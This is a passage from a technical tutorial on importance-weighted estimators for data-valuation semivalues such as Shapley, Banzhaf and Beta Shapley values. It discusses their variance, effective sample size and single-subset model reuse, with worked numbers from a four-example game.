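The difference U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) doesn't depend on the target distribution, so a researcher who saves it along with the size of S can later change the target without training more models.

Kwon and Zou used this form for Beta Shapley values. Their procedure draws each of the n sizes with equal probability, so r_s = 1/n and the weight is n × m_s. Changing α and β changes only the weights. Li and Yu point out that keeping a separate total for each subset size is enough to calculate any value of this type.

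In the four-example game, A1's average contribution is 0.6 for subsets of size 0, 0.2 for size 1, and 0 for sizes 2 and 3. All of A1's values below follow from these four averages when each size is drawn equally often.

| Target | Weights for sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Value of A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.2 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | (0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.15 |
| Beta(4, 1) Shapley | 2.29, 1.14, 0.46, 0.11 | (1.37 + 0.23)/4 = 0.4 |
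| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0 |

OpenDataVal stores marginal contributions in an array indexed by example and subset size, and several of its valuation methods can share one cached array. The same approach works for valuing whole data sources instead of single examples. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values sources of data used to align language models and notes that switching to another semivalue changes only the weights on the contributions.

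It's worth storing both utilities as well as their difference, so that the scale of U can be changed later, and storing the models' predictions, so that accuracy can be replaced with a loss. The record should also include r_s, which is needed to calculate the weights.

The stored results can be combined in two ways. The first multiplies each difference by m_s/r_s and divides the total by K. The second averages the differences within each size, multiplies each average by m_s, and adds the results. The two methods differ when a size happens to be drawn more or less often than expected. If 100 draws with equal size probabilities include the empty set 30 times instead of 25, the first method gives it 20% too much influence in that run, while the second gives it exactly m_0. Li and Yu prefer the second method's formula because none of its multipliers exceeds 1. However, the second method needs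 at least one draw at every size with positive target probability, so 1,000 draws can't cover 50,000 such sizes.

Reweighting works much better from subsets with sizes drawn equally often to the Banzhaf value than from uniformly drawn subsets to the Shapley value. With 24 examples, the largest weight in the first case is about 3.9. In the second, the empty set has a weight of 2²³/24, or about 350,000. Li and Yu tried the second on small image classifiers trained on subsets of 24 images, and found that the error jumped when draws with very large weights appeared. It is therefore better to draw the sizes evenly, or nearly evenly, when expecting to estimate several kinds of value.

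When batches from different samplers are pooled, Owen recommends dividing by the average sampling probability across the batches, which gives a lower variance than keeping the weight from each result's own batch. Suppose half the pairs in the four-example game come from uniformly drawn subsets and half from uniformly drawn sizes. The combined r_s is 3/16, 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, so the Shapley weights are 4/3, 4/5, 4/5 and 4/3. The largest weight is 4/3, compared with 2 when all the subsets are drawn uniformly.

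### The cost of a pair

Each pair requires two training runs and gives one marginal contribution for one example. A hundred pairs for each of 50,000 examples would take 10 million training runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained 40,000 image classifiers a day, and at that rate 10 million runs would take 250 days.

According to Witter and colleagues, a drawback of the method is that a pair of subsets that differs in example i is hard to use for any other example. A researcher can still share some evaluations, though. If the sampler includes every example independently at rate t, the researcher can draw one subset of the n examples and compare it with each of the n subsets that differ from it by one addition or removal. This yields a contribution for every example and, by Pollmann and Staudacher's count, takes n + 1 evaluations of the utility instead of 2n.

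Permutation sampling, the random-order procedure that Ghorbani and Zou used, also shares models between neighbouring pairs. The researcher adds examples one at a time and trains a new model after each addition. Each model is the "after" model for the example just added and the "before" model for the next one. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, describe permutation sampling as a widely used baseline.

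In the order C, A2, A1, A3, the utility rises from 0 to 0.2 when C is added, rises to 0.8 when A2 is added, and then stays at 0.8. So C gets 0.2, A2 gets 0.6, and A1 and A3 get nothing. In another order A1 might come before its duplicates and get the 0.6 instead. Averaged over all 24 orders, each of the four examples gets 0.2.

The examples that come before i in a random order form a subset drawn from the Shapley distribution, so the plain average of i's contributions estimates the Shapley value. Weighting each contribution by n × m_s gives an estimate of any other semivalue instead. Without weights, the contributions in each order add up to U for the full set minus U for the empty set, because every utility in between is added once and subtracted once. Even a poor estimate from a few orders therefore satisfies the efficiency axiom exactly, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual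 values are accurate.

The full and empty sets are the same in every order, so each order after the first requires n − 1 new trainings, about half as many as separate pairs require. A hundred orders for 50,000 examples would still take about 5 million trainings, or 125 days at the same rate.

Wu and colleagues also state that r² log(2/δ)/(2ε²) orders guarantee a chosen accuracy for one example, where r is the range of its marginal contributions, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For A1, whose contributions range from 0 to 0.6, an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability takes 266 orders. This number doesn't depend on n, but the amount of computation per order does.

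Much larger savings require giving up pairs, so that each trained model can inform the values of all the examples.

### Self-normalised weights

The pair estimator divides the weighted total by the number of draws, K. A self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

estimate = Σ ω_s × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / Σ ω_s,

where both sums run over the K sampled pairs. Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so this version works even when the target or sampling probabilities are known only up to a constant.

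It also keeps the estimate within the range of the observed contributions. A1 can no longer get 1.2 from a single draw, and C gets exactly 0.2 with any number of draws.

In exchange, the estimate is biased. UBC's *Importance Sampling*, a set of lecture slides, explains that it is a ratio of two estimates, which is biased in finite samples but converges to the right answer. In the four-example game, the weight cancels when there is only one draw, leaving the raw contribution. If all eight subsets are equally likely, that averages 0.15, the Banzhaf value, when the target is the Shapley value of 0.2. With two draws the average rises to about 0.169. With 100 draws the remaining bias is roughly 0.0007, which is negligible next to a standard error of about 0.035.

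Self-normalisation also needs the full support condition, because the subsets where A1 contributes nothing have to appear in the denominator. A1's ideal sampler draws only the empty set and {C}, and with ordinary weights it gives exactly 0.2. The self-normalised estimate is always 0.6, because A1 contributes 0.6 to both of those subsets.

Self-normalising can hide a gap in coverage, because dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1 whether or not the sampler reaches the whole target. It's therefore important to check the average weight before dividing. For most data valuation problems, where m_s and r_s are both known exactly, ordinary weights are the simpler default. Self-normalised weights are worth trying when the contributions are nearly constant, as C's are.

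### Calculating the weights

The formulas for m_s and r_s often contain binomial coefficients too large for a computer's standard number format, even though the weights themselves may be moderate in size. According to the documentation of shapiq, a software package for Shapley values, the largest coefficient overflows when n is about 1,029. With 2,000 examples, uniformly drawn subsets and the Shapley value as the target, the weight at size 1,000 is about 0.028, but its formula contains a binomial coefficient of about 10⁶⁰⁰.

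The solution is to work in logarithms:

log ω_s = log m_s − log r_s,

log (a choose b) = logΓ(a + 1) − logΓ(b + 1) − logΓ(a − b + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Most numerical libraries have a function for logΓ. The code should take the exponential only at the end, after the large terms have cancelled. Logarithms prevent overflow in the intermediate steps, but a weight that really is enormous stays enormous.

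A small game with a known answer is a good test for the finished code. With the Shapley value as the target, running each of the eight subsets of the four-example game once should give 0.2 for both A1 and C. C's result tests whether the weights average 1. A1's result also tests whether each weight is matched to the right subset size, so it can reveal an off-by-one error that C's would not.

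## Calculating how much the weights raise the variance

Importance weights keep the pair estimator correct on average for any sampler that covers the target distribution, so such samplers differ only in how much their estimates vary. An exact formula gives this variance, but it depends on the size of example i's contributions, which is unknown in advance. Rough guesses of that size are often enough to tell whether a mismatch between the sampling and target distributions is harmless or would ruin the estimate.

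### The variance of one weighted pair

One repetition of the pair estimator gives the weighted contribution ω_s × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]. The variance of any random quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The mean here is i's value, so only the mean square is left to calculate:

1. Let q_s be the average of i's squared marginal contributions over all subsets of size s.
2. Among draws of size s, the mean square of the weighted contribution is ω_s² × q_s.
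3. The sampler picks size s with probability r_s, so the overall mean square is Σ r_s × ω_s² × q_s.
4. Substituting ω_s = m_s/r_s cancels one factor of r_s.

The result is

variance of one weighted pair = Σ (m_s²/r_s) × q_s − (value of i)².

Averaging K independent pairs divides this variance by K. Pollmann and Staudacher prove a version of the formula that sums over individual subsets instead of sizes, so it also covers samplers that favour some subsets over others of the same size. For direct sampling, where all the weights are 1, the formula matched the spread of simulated estimates in voting games with seven players.

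In the four-example game, A1 contributes 0.6 to the empty set, so q_0 = 0.36. It contributes 0.6 to one of the three subsets of size 1 and nothing to the other two, so q_1 = 0.36/3 = 0.12. Both q_2 and q_3 are 0. When the target is A1's Shapley value of 0.2, every m_s is 1/4. Direct sampling also uses r_s = 1/4, which gives

(0.36 + 0.12)/4 − 0.04 = 0.08.

If the researcher instead draws each of the eight subsets with probability 1/8, m_s²/r_s is 1/2 for size 0 and 1/6 for size 1, so the variance is

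0.36/2 + 0.12/6 − 0.04 = 0.16.

The mismatch doubles the number of pairs needed for the same standard error. Three-quarters of A1's value comes from the empty set, and this sampler draws the empty set half as often.

The opposite mismatch does not raise the variance for A1. If the target is the Banzhaf value and the researcher draws the four sizes equally often, the variance is 0.0675, exactly the same as with direct sampling. Drawing the empty set more often offsets drawing subsets of size 1 less often.

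### Which sizes to draw

The value of i is fixed, so the best sampler is the one that makes Σ m_s²q_s/r_s as small as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any probabilities r_s that add up to 1,

Σ m_s²q_s/r_s ≥ (Σ m_s√q_s)²,

with equality when r_s is proportional to m_s√q_s. The best sampler therefore draws each size in proportion to its target probability times the root-mean-square contribution at that size. This is Owen's general rule (target probability times the magnitude of the result) applied to a sampler that can choose the size of a subset but not its members.

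Direct sampling is one of the options in this comparison, so the best sampler can't have a higher variance. Its variance is lower unless the root-mean-square contribution is the same at every subset size in the target. Importance sampling can therefore lower the variance as well as raise it.

For A1, the best sampler draws the empty set 63% of the time and a subset of size 1 the other 37%. The variance is (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.346)² − 0.04, or about 0.016, a fifth of what direct sampling gives. The remaining variance comes from size 1, where the sampler can't draw {C} more often than {A2} or {A3}.

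That sampler would be a bad choice for C because it never draws sizes 2 and 3. C's estimate would converge to 0.1, half its true value, and its variance of only 0.0008 per pair would make it look very precise.

C contributes 0.2 to every subset, so direct sampling gives its value exactly, with zero variance. If the researcher instead draws the eight subsets with equal probability, the weights alone raise the variance of the estimate to 0.013.

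The table compares these samplers with two compromises.

| Sampler | r_0, r_1, r_2, r_3 | Variance for A1 | Variance for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| All eight subsets equally likely | 0.125, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| Best for A1 | 0.63, 0.37, 0, 0 | 0.016 | 0.0008, around the wrong value |
| Half direct, half best for A1 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
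| Lowest total over all four examples | 0.51, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.025 |

The half-and-half sampler is a defensive mixture, which Owen credits to Hesterberg (1995). If a fraction a of the draws comes from the target distribution, no weight can exceed 1/a, whatever distribution the other draws come from. Owen suggests setting a to a tenth or a half. In this game a tenth is too little. It lowers A1's variance to 0.019 but raises C's to 0.17, because draws of sizes 2 and 3 become rare and get weights of 10.

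The last sampler in the table draws each size in proportion to m_s times the square root of q_s summed over all the examples. It suits a researcher who wants one sampler for the whole dataset.

In practice the researcher has to estimate q_s, perhaps from a small pilot run, which can easily miss rare contributions. With three pilot draws at size 1, there is a 30% chance that A1 contributes nothing in any of them. If the researcher then stopped drawing size 1, the estimate for A1 would converge to 0.15 instead of 0.2. A defensive mixture prevents this by keeping some probability on every size in the target.

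Covert and colleagues found that contributions shrink as the dataset grows and vary most in small subsets, which suggests drawing small subsets more often than they occur under the target distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that with 1,000 examples the root-mean-square contribution to a subset of size s is proportional to 1/(s + 1). The best sampler for the Shapley value would then make the mean square of the weighted contributions about 29 times smaller than direct sampling would.

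Small subsets also take less time to train on. For a fixed amount of computing time, the mean square is lowest when r_s is proportional to m_s√q_s divided by the square root of the training time at size s. So if one subset takes four times as long to train on as another, all else being equal, the researcher should draw the slower subset half as often.

### How the cost grows with the dataset

When the contributions are about equally large at every size, so that q_s is a constant q, the formula simplifies to

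variance of one weighted pair = (Σ m_s²/r_s) × q − (value of i)².

The sum Σ m_s²/r_s is the average of the squared weight ω_s² over the sampler's draws. When the sampler covers the whole target, the weights average 1, so their mean square is 1 plus their variance and can't be less than 1.

If an example's contributions vary a lot compared with their average, its squared value is negligible and the weights multiply the variance by the mean squared weight. C's contributions don't vary, so its direct variance is zero. The weights add variance equal to C's squared value times (the mean squared weight minus 1), which is 0.04 × 1/3 = 0.013 when all eight subsets are equally likely.

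The mean squared weight depends only on the two distributions, so a researcher can calculate it before training any models. Suppose that the researcher draws all sizes equally often, as direct sampling for the Shapley value does, but wants the Banzhaf value. Then r_s = 1/n and m_s = (n−1 choose s)/2ⁿ⁻¹. The squares of the binomial coefficients (n−1 choose s) add up to (2n−2 choose n−1), so

mean squared weight = n × (2n−2 choose n−1)/4ⁿ⁻¹,

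which is close to √(n/π).

| n | Mean squared weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 126 | 178 |

With a small dataset, the weights only modestly increase the number of pairs needed. With 50,000 examples, the researcher would need about 126 times as many pairs as with direct Banzhaf sampling, because only a small share of the draws have sizes close to 25,000, where the Banzhaf value has nearly all its probability.

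The weights raise the variance much less when the same draws are used to estimate Beta Shapley values. Li and Yu show in a proof that if the probability density of the inclusion rate t never exceeds some number B, m_s is at most B/n. The weights n × m_s are therefore at most B for a dataset of any size. For Beta(16, 1), B is 16, and the mean squared weight is about 8 with 200 examples and approaches 8.3 as n grows.

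Going from uniformly drawn subsets to the Shapley value is far worse. The mean squared weight is

(2ⁿ⁻¹/n²) × Σ 1/(n−1 choose s),

which is only 4/3 in the four-example game but about 30,500 at n = 24 and more than 10²⁶ at n = 100. With 24 examples, about 95% of it comes from the empty set and the set of all 23 other examples, which together make up one draw in 4.2 million.

Even two fixed inclusion rates that look similar can be too far apart for reweighting. If the sampler includes each example with probability t and the target includes each with probability u,

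mean squared weight = [u²/t + (1 − u)²/(1 − t)]ⁿ⁻¹.

Moving from t = 0.5 to u = 0.6 gives 1.04ⁿ⁻¹, which is 2.5 with 24 examples and about 10¹⁷ with 1,000. Moving from 0.5 to 0.51 gives only 1.5 with 1,000 examples, but about 480 million with 50,000. With 50,000 examples, the subset sizes at t = 0.5 have a standard deviation of about 112, and the average size at 0.51 is 500 higher, so the two distributions of subset size barely overlap.

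A researcher with models trained on random halves of a large dataset should therefore report the value at t = 0.5, because reweighting to a nearby rate would make the estimate useless. If contributions shrink with dataset size at the rates Covert and colleagues most often found, a 2% change in size changes a contribution by only 2% or 3%, so leaving out the weights introduces little bias.

### Effective sample size

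The effective sample size expresses the same cost as a number of draws:

effective sample size = (Σ ω)²/Σ ω²,

where both sums run over the K draws. It equals K when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. When the weights average 1 and K is large, it is close to K divided by the mean squared weight. A thousand pairs drawn equally often at every size are therefore worth about 356 direct draws for the Banzhaf value with 24 examples, 56 with 1,000 examples and 8 with 50,000.

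Engineers use the same measure when they reuse logged data. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes using a Microsoft support chatbot's past conversations to predict how well a new policy for choosing its replies would work. In the paper's example, a chatbot follows its old policy 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of 20 actions at random. An action that the old system took only by chance, 0.5% of the time, gets a weight of 200 when the new policy always chooses it. If the new policy agrees with the old one only half the time, the effective sample size is about 1% of the data. For the Microsoft chatbot, training new policies to stay closer to the old one raised the effective sample size fivefold with little effect on average performance.

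Owen explains that the formula assumes the results all have the same variance and the weights are fixed numbers unrelated to the results. In data valuation, the results and the weights both depend on the size of the subset. For two samplers in the table above, the formula gives similar effective sample sizes per 100 pairs, 75 when all eight subsets are equally likely and 74 for the half-and-half mixture. But A1's variance is 0.16 with the first and 0.035 with the second, so for A1, 100 pairs give the same variance as 50 direct draws in the first case and about 227 in the second.

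Owen's slides include a more extreme case, estimating the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. His first attempt at importance sampling used 10,000 draws and had an effective sample size of 4.9, with 43% of the total weight on one draw. A better sampler used 200,000 draws and had an effective sample size of about 7,470. By that measure it lost 96% of its draws, but its variance was about 1,200 times lower than direct sampling would have given, because it concentrated on the rare cases where the project took more than 70 days.

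A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. The best sampler for A1 has an effective sample size of 93 out of 100, yet it misses half the target and gets C's value wrong by a factor of two. An effective sample size calculated from the draws can also be far too high if they happen to miss the rare large weights.

The effective sample size is most useful for warning that a planned reweighting is hopeless. Putting rough guesses for q_s into the variance formula is a better way to choose between two reasonable samplers.

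### Bounds based on the largest weight

Li and Yu analyse the cost through the largest weight instead. They call the weights "amplifying scalars", because a weight above 1 magnifies the contribution it multiplies. If U always lies between −1 and 1 and no weight exceeds C_max, a weighted contribution lies between −2C_max and 2C_max. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded random quantities, then gives a sufficient number of pairs:

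K ≥ (8C_max²/ε²) × log(2/δ),

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ the probability of exceeding it. With the sizes drawn equally often and the Banzhaf value as the target, C_max grows like √n, so the bound grows in proportion to n. Li and Yu note that it may not be tight.

The exact variance shows that it isn't. The bound allows for the largest weight on every draw, but large weights are rare by construction. A size with weight ω_s comes up with probability m_s/ω_s, so doubling its weight also means drawing it half as often. That cancels one of the two factors of ω_s in the squared weight, and

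mean squared weight = Σ r_s × ω_s² = Σ m_s × ω_s ≤ C_max.

The mean square of the weighted contributions is therefore at most C_max times the mean square under direct sampling, while the bound grows with C_max². With 1,000 examples, subset sizes drawn equally often and a Banzhaf target, C_max² is about 640 and the mean squared weight is 18.

In the four-example game, drawing all eight subsets equally often gives C_max = 2 for the Shapley value. Under the bound, this requires four times as many pairs as direct sampling, but A1's exact variance only doubles. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, the bound requires about 47,000 pairs, while a normal approximation using A1's variance of 0.16 gives about 250. The bound is so much higher partly because it must hold for any utility between −1 and 1, including ones far more variable than this game's. This makes it a safe guarantee, but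 too loose for planning how much training to do.

Li and Yu also tested weighted estimators on real models. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on subsets of a set of 24 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, using the model's loss as U. With only 24 images, they could calculate the exact values from all 16.8 million subsets. They fixed the random seed to remove training noise and averaged each estimator's error over 30 runs.

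They saw the sudden jumps in error when they reweighted uniformly drawn subsets to estimate the Shapley value, and they blamed very large weights. They gave the largest weight as 2²⁴/24, but their own definitions make S a subset of the other 23 images, so the largest weight is half that, 2²³/24 or about 350,000.

The probabilities make their explanation plausible. Their main experiments allowed 20,000 utility evaluations per example, enough for 10,000 pairs. For any one example, the chance of drawing the empty set or the full set of 23 is then about 1 in 420. One such draw would change the example's estimate by about 35 times the contribution measured in that draw. Subsets of size 1 or 22 have weights of about 15,200, so drawing one changes the estimate by about 1.5 times the measured contribution. With 24 examples to value, about three runs in four would include at least one subset of size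 1 or 22.

### Whether removing the weights solves the problem

An estimator can avoid importance weights by first averaging the stored contributions within each subset size. Li and Yu call this estimator WeightedSHAP, after Kwon and Zou's method that used it, and call the ordinary weighted version the weighted sampling lift (WSL).

The variance of WeightedSHAP nevertheless contains the same factor m_s²/r_s. Diehl and Wilson derive the variance of an estimator of this kind that makes B independent draws at each size. In the notation used here it is

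Σ m_s² × v_s/B,

where v_s is the variance of i's contributions among subsets of size s. The total number of pairs is K = nB and each size gets a share r_s = 1/n of them, so this equals

(1/K) × Σ (m_s²/r_s) × v_s.

This variance has v_s where WSL's has q_s, and it subtracts no squared value. WeightedSHAP removes the part of the variance that comes from drawing sizes with different average contributions. The variation within each size remains, and a poor match between r_s and m_s still magnifies it. For A1's Shapley value, with all sizes drawn equally often, WSL has a variance of 0.08 per pair and WeightedSHAP has 0.02. All the importance weights are 1 in this case, so the reduction can't come from removing them.

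Witter and colleagues compared the two estimators on 12 different values. They measured the squared error of the estimated values divided by the sum of the squared true values.

| Value estimated | WSL | WeightedSHAP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.0064 | 0.0027 | 2.4 |
| Beta(8, 8) Shapley | 0.067 | 0.032 | 2.1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 0.7 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 2.4 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.150 | 1.7 |
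| Mean over all 12 values | 0.125 | 0.060 | 2.1 |

WeightedSHAP had about half of WSL's error on average, but the missing weights do not seem to explain this. By Li and Yu's definition, WSL's weights are all 1 when the target is the Shapley value, and WeightedSHAP's advantage there was at least as large as in the other rows. The advantage also did not grow with the weights. It was the smallest in the table for weighted Banzhaf values at t = 0.9, where the mean squared weight is above 5. Both estimators did much worse on that value than on the Shapley value, which is expected if they share the factor m_s²/r_s.

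These tests concerned feature attribution, which divides a single prediction among the model's inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Evaluating U there means running a trained model with some inputs replaced by baseline values, so there is no retraining or training noise. The datasets had at least 30 features, and 40 evaluations per feature would allow only 20 separate pairs, fewer than the subset sizes that WeightedSHAP needs to cover. The twofold advantage may therefore not hold for training examples.

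## Using each trained model for every example

A pair of models measures the effect of one example, but each model's score also depends on which other examples were in its training set. The single-subset estimator therefore trains each model on one random subset and uses the score to update the values of all n examples, with a positive weight for examples in the subset and a negative weight for those outside it. Wang and Jia call this maximum sample reuse.

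### From pairs to single subsets

The estimator comes from rearranging the definition of i's value:

1. Split the sum over pairs into Σ p_s × U(S ∪ {i}) minus Σ p_s × U(S).
2. Write R for any training set in either sum. The sets with a plus sign all contain i, and the sets with a minus sign all lack it, so each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the data appears exactly once.
3. Let s be the number of examples in R other than i. Then

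value of i = Σ ± p_s × U(R),

with a plus sign if R contains i and a minus sign if it doesn't. If the sampler draws R with probability Q(R), multiplying each score by ± p_s/Q(R) and averaging over the trained models gives an unbiased estimate. Only the weight depends on i, so one training run serves all n examples. Witter and colleagues give this formula for any choice of p_s.

Suppose each example in the four-example game enters R with probability 1/2. The Banzhaf weights are then 2 for examples in R and −2 for the rest. A model trained on {A1, C} scores 0.8, so it adds 1.6 to the running totals for A1 and C and subtracts 1.6 from those for A2 and A3. None of these numbers is a useful estimate by itself, but each example's average over all subsets is its Banzhaf value. For A1, that average is the mean score with A1, 0.7, minus the mean score without it, 0.55, which gives 0.15.

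### Training as a randomised experiment

If each example enters R independently at rate t, and the target is the weighted Banzhaf value at the same rate, nearly everything in the weight cancels:

- for an example in R, tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ divided by tˢ⁺¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ is 1/t;
- for an example outside R, tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ divided by tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ is 1/(1 − t), which enters with a minus sign.

Statisticians use the same weights, called inverse-probability weights, to analyse randomised experiments. If 30% of the patients in a trial receive a drug, dividing the treated patients' outcomes by 0.3 and the others' by 0.7 makes each group represent the whole trial. In Lin and colleagues' version, each model corresponds to a patient and each training example to a drug. Because each example is included independently of the others, the models trained with example i and those trained without it have the same mix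 of other examples on average, so the other examples add noise to the estimate for i but don't bias it.

The random subsets don't depend on the behaviour under study, so Lin and colleagues train the models once and reuse them for each new question, such as why a particular image was misclassified. For 10,000 models and 50,000 examples, the record of which examples went into which model takes only about 63 megabytes at one bit per entry.

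### What reuse costs

Subtracting the two scores in a pair removes whatever the two models have in common, an advantage lost when subsets are used singly. Witter and colleagues point out that the pair estimator's variance depends on squared differences between neighbouring utilities, while the single-subset estimator's variance depends on squared utilities, which are usually much larger.

In the four-example game, suppose we train T models to estimate all four Banzhaf values. Each pair takes two models, so each example gets T/8 pairs. For A1, the variance of one pair's result is 0.0675, so the variance of the estimate is 0.54/T. With single subsets, all T models contribute to A1's estimate. The mean of U² over the 16 subsets is 0.44 and every squared weight is 4, so the variance is (4 × 0.44 − 0.15²)/T, or 1.74/T. Reuse gives A1 eight times as many weighted results as pairs do, but each result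 has about 26 times the variance.

Most of that variability comes from the overall level of U, which has nothing to do with A1. Adding 1 to every score would leave all the values and the pair estimator unchanged, but would raise the single-subset variance from 1.74/T to 10.7/T. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the expected estimate, because the weights average zero (t × 1/t − (1 − t) × 1/(1 − t) = 0). Subtracting the mean utility of 0.625 reduces A1's variance to 0.175/T, a third of the pair estimator's variance.

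| Estimator, with T models in total | Variance for A1 | Variance for C |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.54/T | 0 |
| Single subsets | 1.74/T | 1.72/T |
| Single subsets, mean utility subtracted | 0.175/T | 0.158/T |

In practice the mean has to be estimated from the same models, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as T grows.

For any dataset, pairs leave T/(2n) results per example, so single subsets have the lower variance when

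n > (variance from one single-subset model) / (2 × variance from one pair).

With A1's variances, the threshold is 12.9 without centring and 1.3 with it. C has no threshold, because pairs measure a constant contribution exactly.

Having thousands of examples does not guarantee that single subsets have lower variance than pairs, because contributions usually shrink as the dataset grows, which lowers the variance of pairs too. At t = 1/2, the Efron–Stein inequality implies that four times the variance of U is at most the sum of all the examples' mean squared contributions. Centred single subsets therefore have the lower variance, averaged over the examples, whenever the contributions' average variance is at least as large as the average squared value, whatever the size of the dataset. This condition is mild for a noisy measure such as one prediction, but it fails when most examples behave like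 C and add nearly the same amount to every subset.

### Inclusion rates near 0 and 1

At rate t, the mean squared weight is

t × 1/t² + (1 − t) × 1/(1 − t)² = 1/(t(1 − t)).

This is 4 at t = 0.5, about 11 at t = 0.1 and about 101 at t = 0.01. The few models that contain i get very large weights at low rates, as do the few that lack it at high rates.

Estimating the Shapley value by drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 generally gives an estimate with infinite variance, because the average of 1/(t(1 − t)) over that interval is infinite. The estimate may look stable for thousands of models until a draw with t = 0.0001 happens to include i and multiplies one score by 10,000.

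Lin and colleagues' remedy is to draw t uniformly between ε and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the mean squared weight is only 9.4. The target is then no longer exactly the Shapley value, but they prove a limit on the difference. If U lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when examples are added, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of n values is at most

4ε + 2√(2ε).

The proof starts from the fact that truncation multiplies any subset's probability by at most 1/(1 − 2ε), which is about 1.02 when ε = 0.01. So no value can rise by more than about 2%. A value can fall by much more if the example matters only in tiny or nearly complete subsets, but it can't fall below zero. Since the Shapley values add up to at most 1, these limits on individual values also limit the total distance.

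The bound is loose. At ε = 0.01 it allows a distance of 0.32, but the distance in the four-example game is only 0.0034, because the three duplicates each fall from 0.2 to 0.198 and C doesn't change. The assumption that more data never hurts is also doubtful when some labels are wrong. Without it, Lin and colleagues prove only that each value is off by at most 8ε, or 0.08 at ε = 0.01, which is of little use for valuing one example among thousands.

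They also describe a version with smaller weights. It draws extreme rates more often, with probability proportional to the target density times 1/(t(1 − t)), and uses the weights v(1 − t) and −vt, where v is the average of 1/(t(1 − t)) under the target. With ε = 0.01, this reduces the largest weight from 100 to 9.3. The mean squared weight stays at 9.4, so this version helps by protecting against rare, extreme results. Combined with regression, it gave their best Shapley estimates.

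Truncation is avoidable, however. The variance is infinite because the weights divide by t, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. Weights based on the size of R have finite variance, because a finite dataset has only finitely many subsets and each gets a finite weight. When t is uniform, the size k of R is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to n, and the correct weights are (n + 1)/k for examples in R and −(n + 1)/(n − k) for those outside. With 50,000 examples, their mean square is about 23.

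### Averages instead of weights

Wang and Jia estimate Banzhaf values with a difference in means, which is the average score of the models that contain i minus the average score of the models that lack it. The only difference from the weighted estimator is that it divides by the actual number of models in each group instead of the expected number, T/2. This also centres the scores automatically, because adding a constant to U raises both averages equally. With many models, its variance for A1 is again 0.175/T.

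Wang and Jia tested this method on ten synthetic data points, few enough to compute the exact values, using a deterministic training procedure. Its error fell much faster than that of the method using pairs.

They also prove that no sampling distribution makes this simple difference equal to the Shapley value. (It does work for a weighted Banzhaf value at any fixed t, with subsets drawn at that rate.) Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, get around this by alternating between two distributions. One draws size k with probability proportional to 1/k and updates the "with" averages of the examples in the set. The other uses 1/(n − k) and updates the "without" averages of the examples outside it. After 2n trainings to start the averages, the variance of i's estimate is at most

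2H_n/(T − 2n) × (variance of U with i + variance of U without i),

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and both variances are taken under the Shapley distribution. For A1 this is 0.5/(T − 8), compared with 0.64/T for pairs. The method reuses models only partially, since each model updates on average a share 1/H_n of the examples. With 50,000 examples, that is about 9%.

A finer division lets every model update every example again. Li and Yu's one-sample-fits-all method keeps separate averages for each example and each subset size, then combines them:

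value of i = Σ m_s × (average U of sets of size s + 1 with i − average U of sets of size s without i).

As with pairs averaged by size, no multiplier exceeds 1, and changing m_s gives any other semivalue from the same models. Kolpaczki and colleagues also divide by size in a second version of their method. Dividing by size also removes the variation in U between sizes. If U depended only on the number of examples, the estimate would be exact once every average had at least one entry.

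Filling all those averages is difficult. With 50,000 examples there are about 5 billion of them, which take up 40 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Li and Yu also compute the averages for subset sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n exactly, which takes 2n + 2 trainings, or about 100,000. If the researcher can train only 10,000 models in total, most sizes never come up, and the algorithm leaves their averages at zero.

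Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, show that replacing the actual counts with expected counts turns this method back into a weighted single-subset estimator. That version needs only one running total per example and works even if some subset sizes are never drawn. It is no longer centred automatically, so Adalina estimates the constant to subtract as it runs. They note that, for the Shapley value, one can subtract any function f of subset size instead of a constant. One must then also subtract f from the values of the full and empty sets, and add (f(n) − f(0))/n back to each example's estimate.

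### Which sizes to draw

Let g_k be the probability of drawing a training set of size k, with all sets of that size equally likely. The single-subset weights are then

m_s × n/(k × g_k) for examples in the set,

−m_s × n/((n − k) × g_k) for examples outside it,

where s is again the number of other examples in the set. The full and empty sets can be left out of the sampling, because training on each of them once gives their exact contribution to every value.

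Averaged over the examples, the mean squared weight is

D = Σ (n/g_k) × (a²/k + b²/(n − k)),

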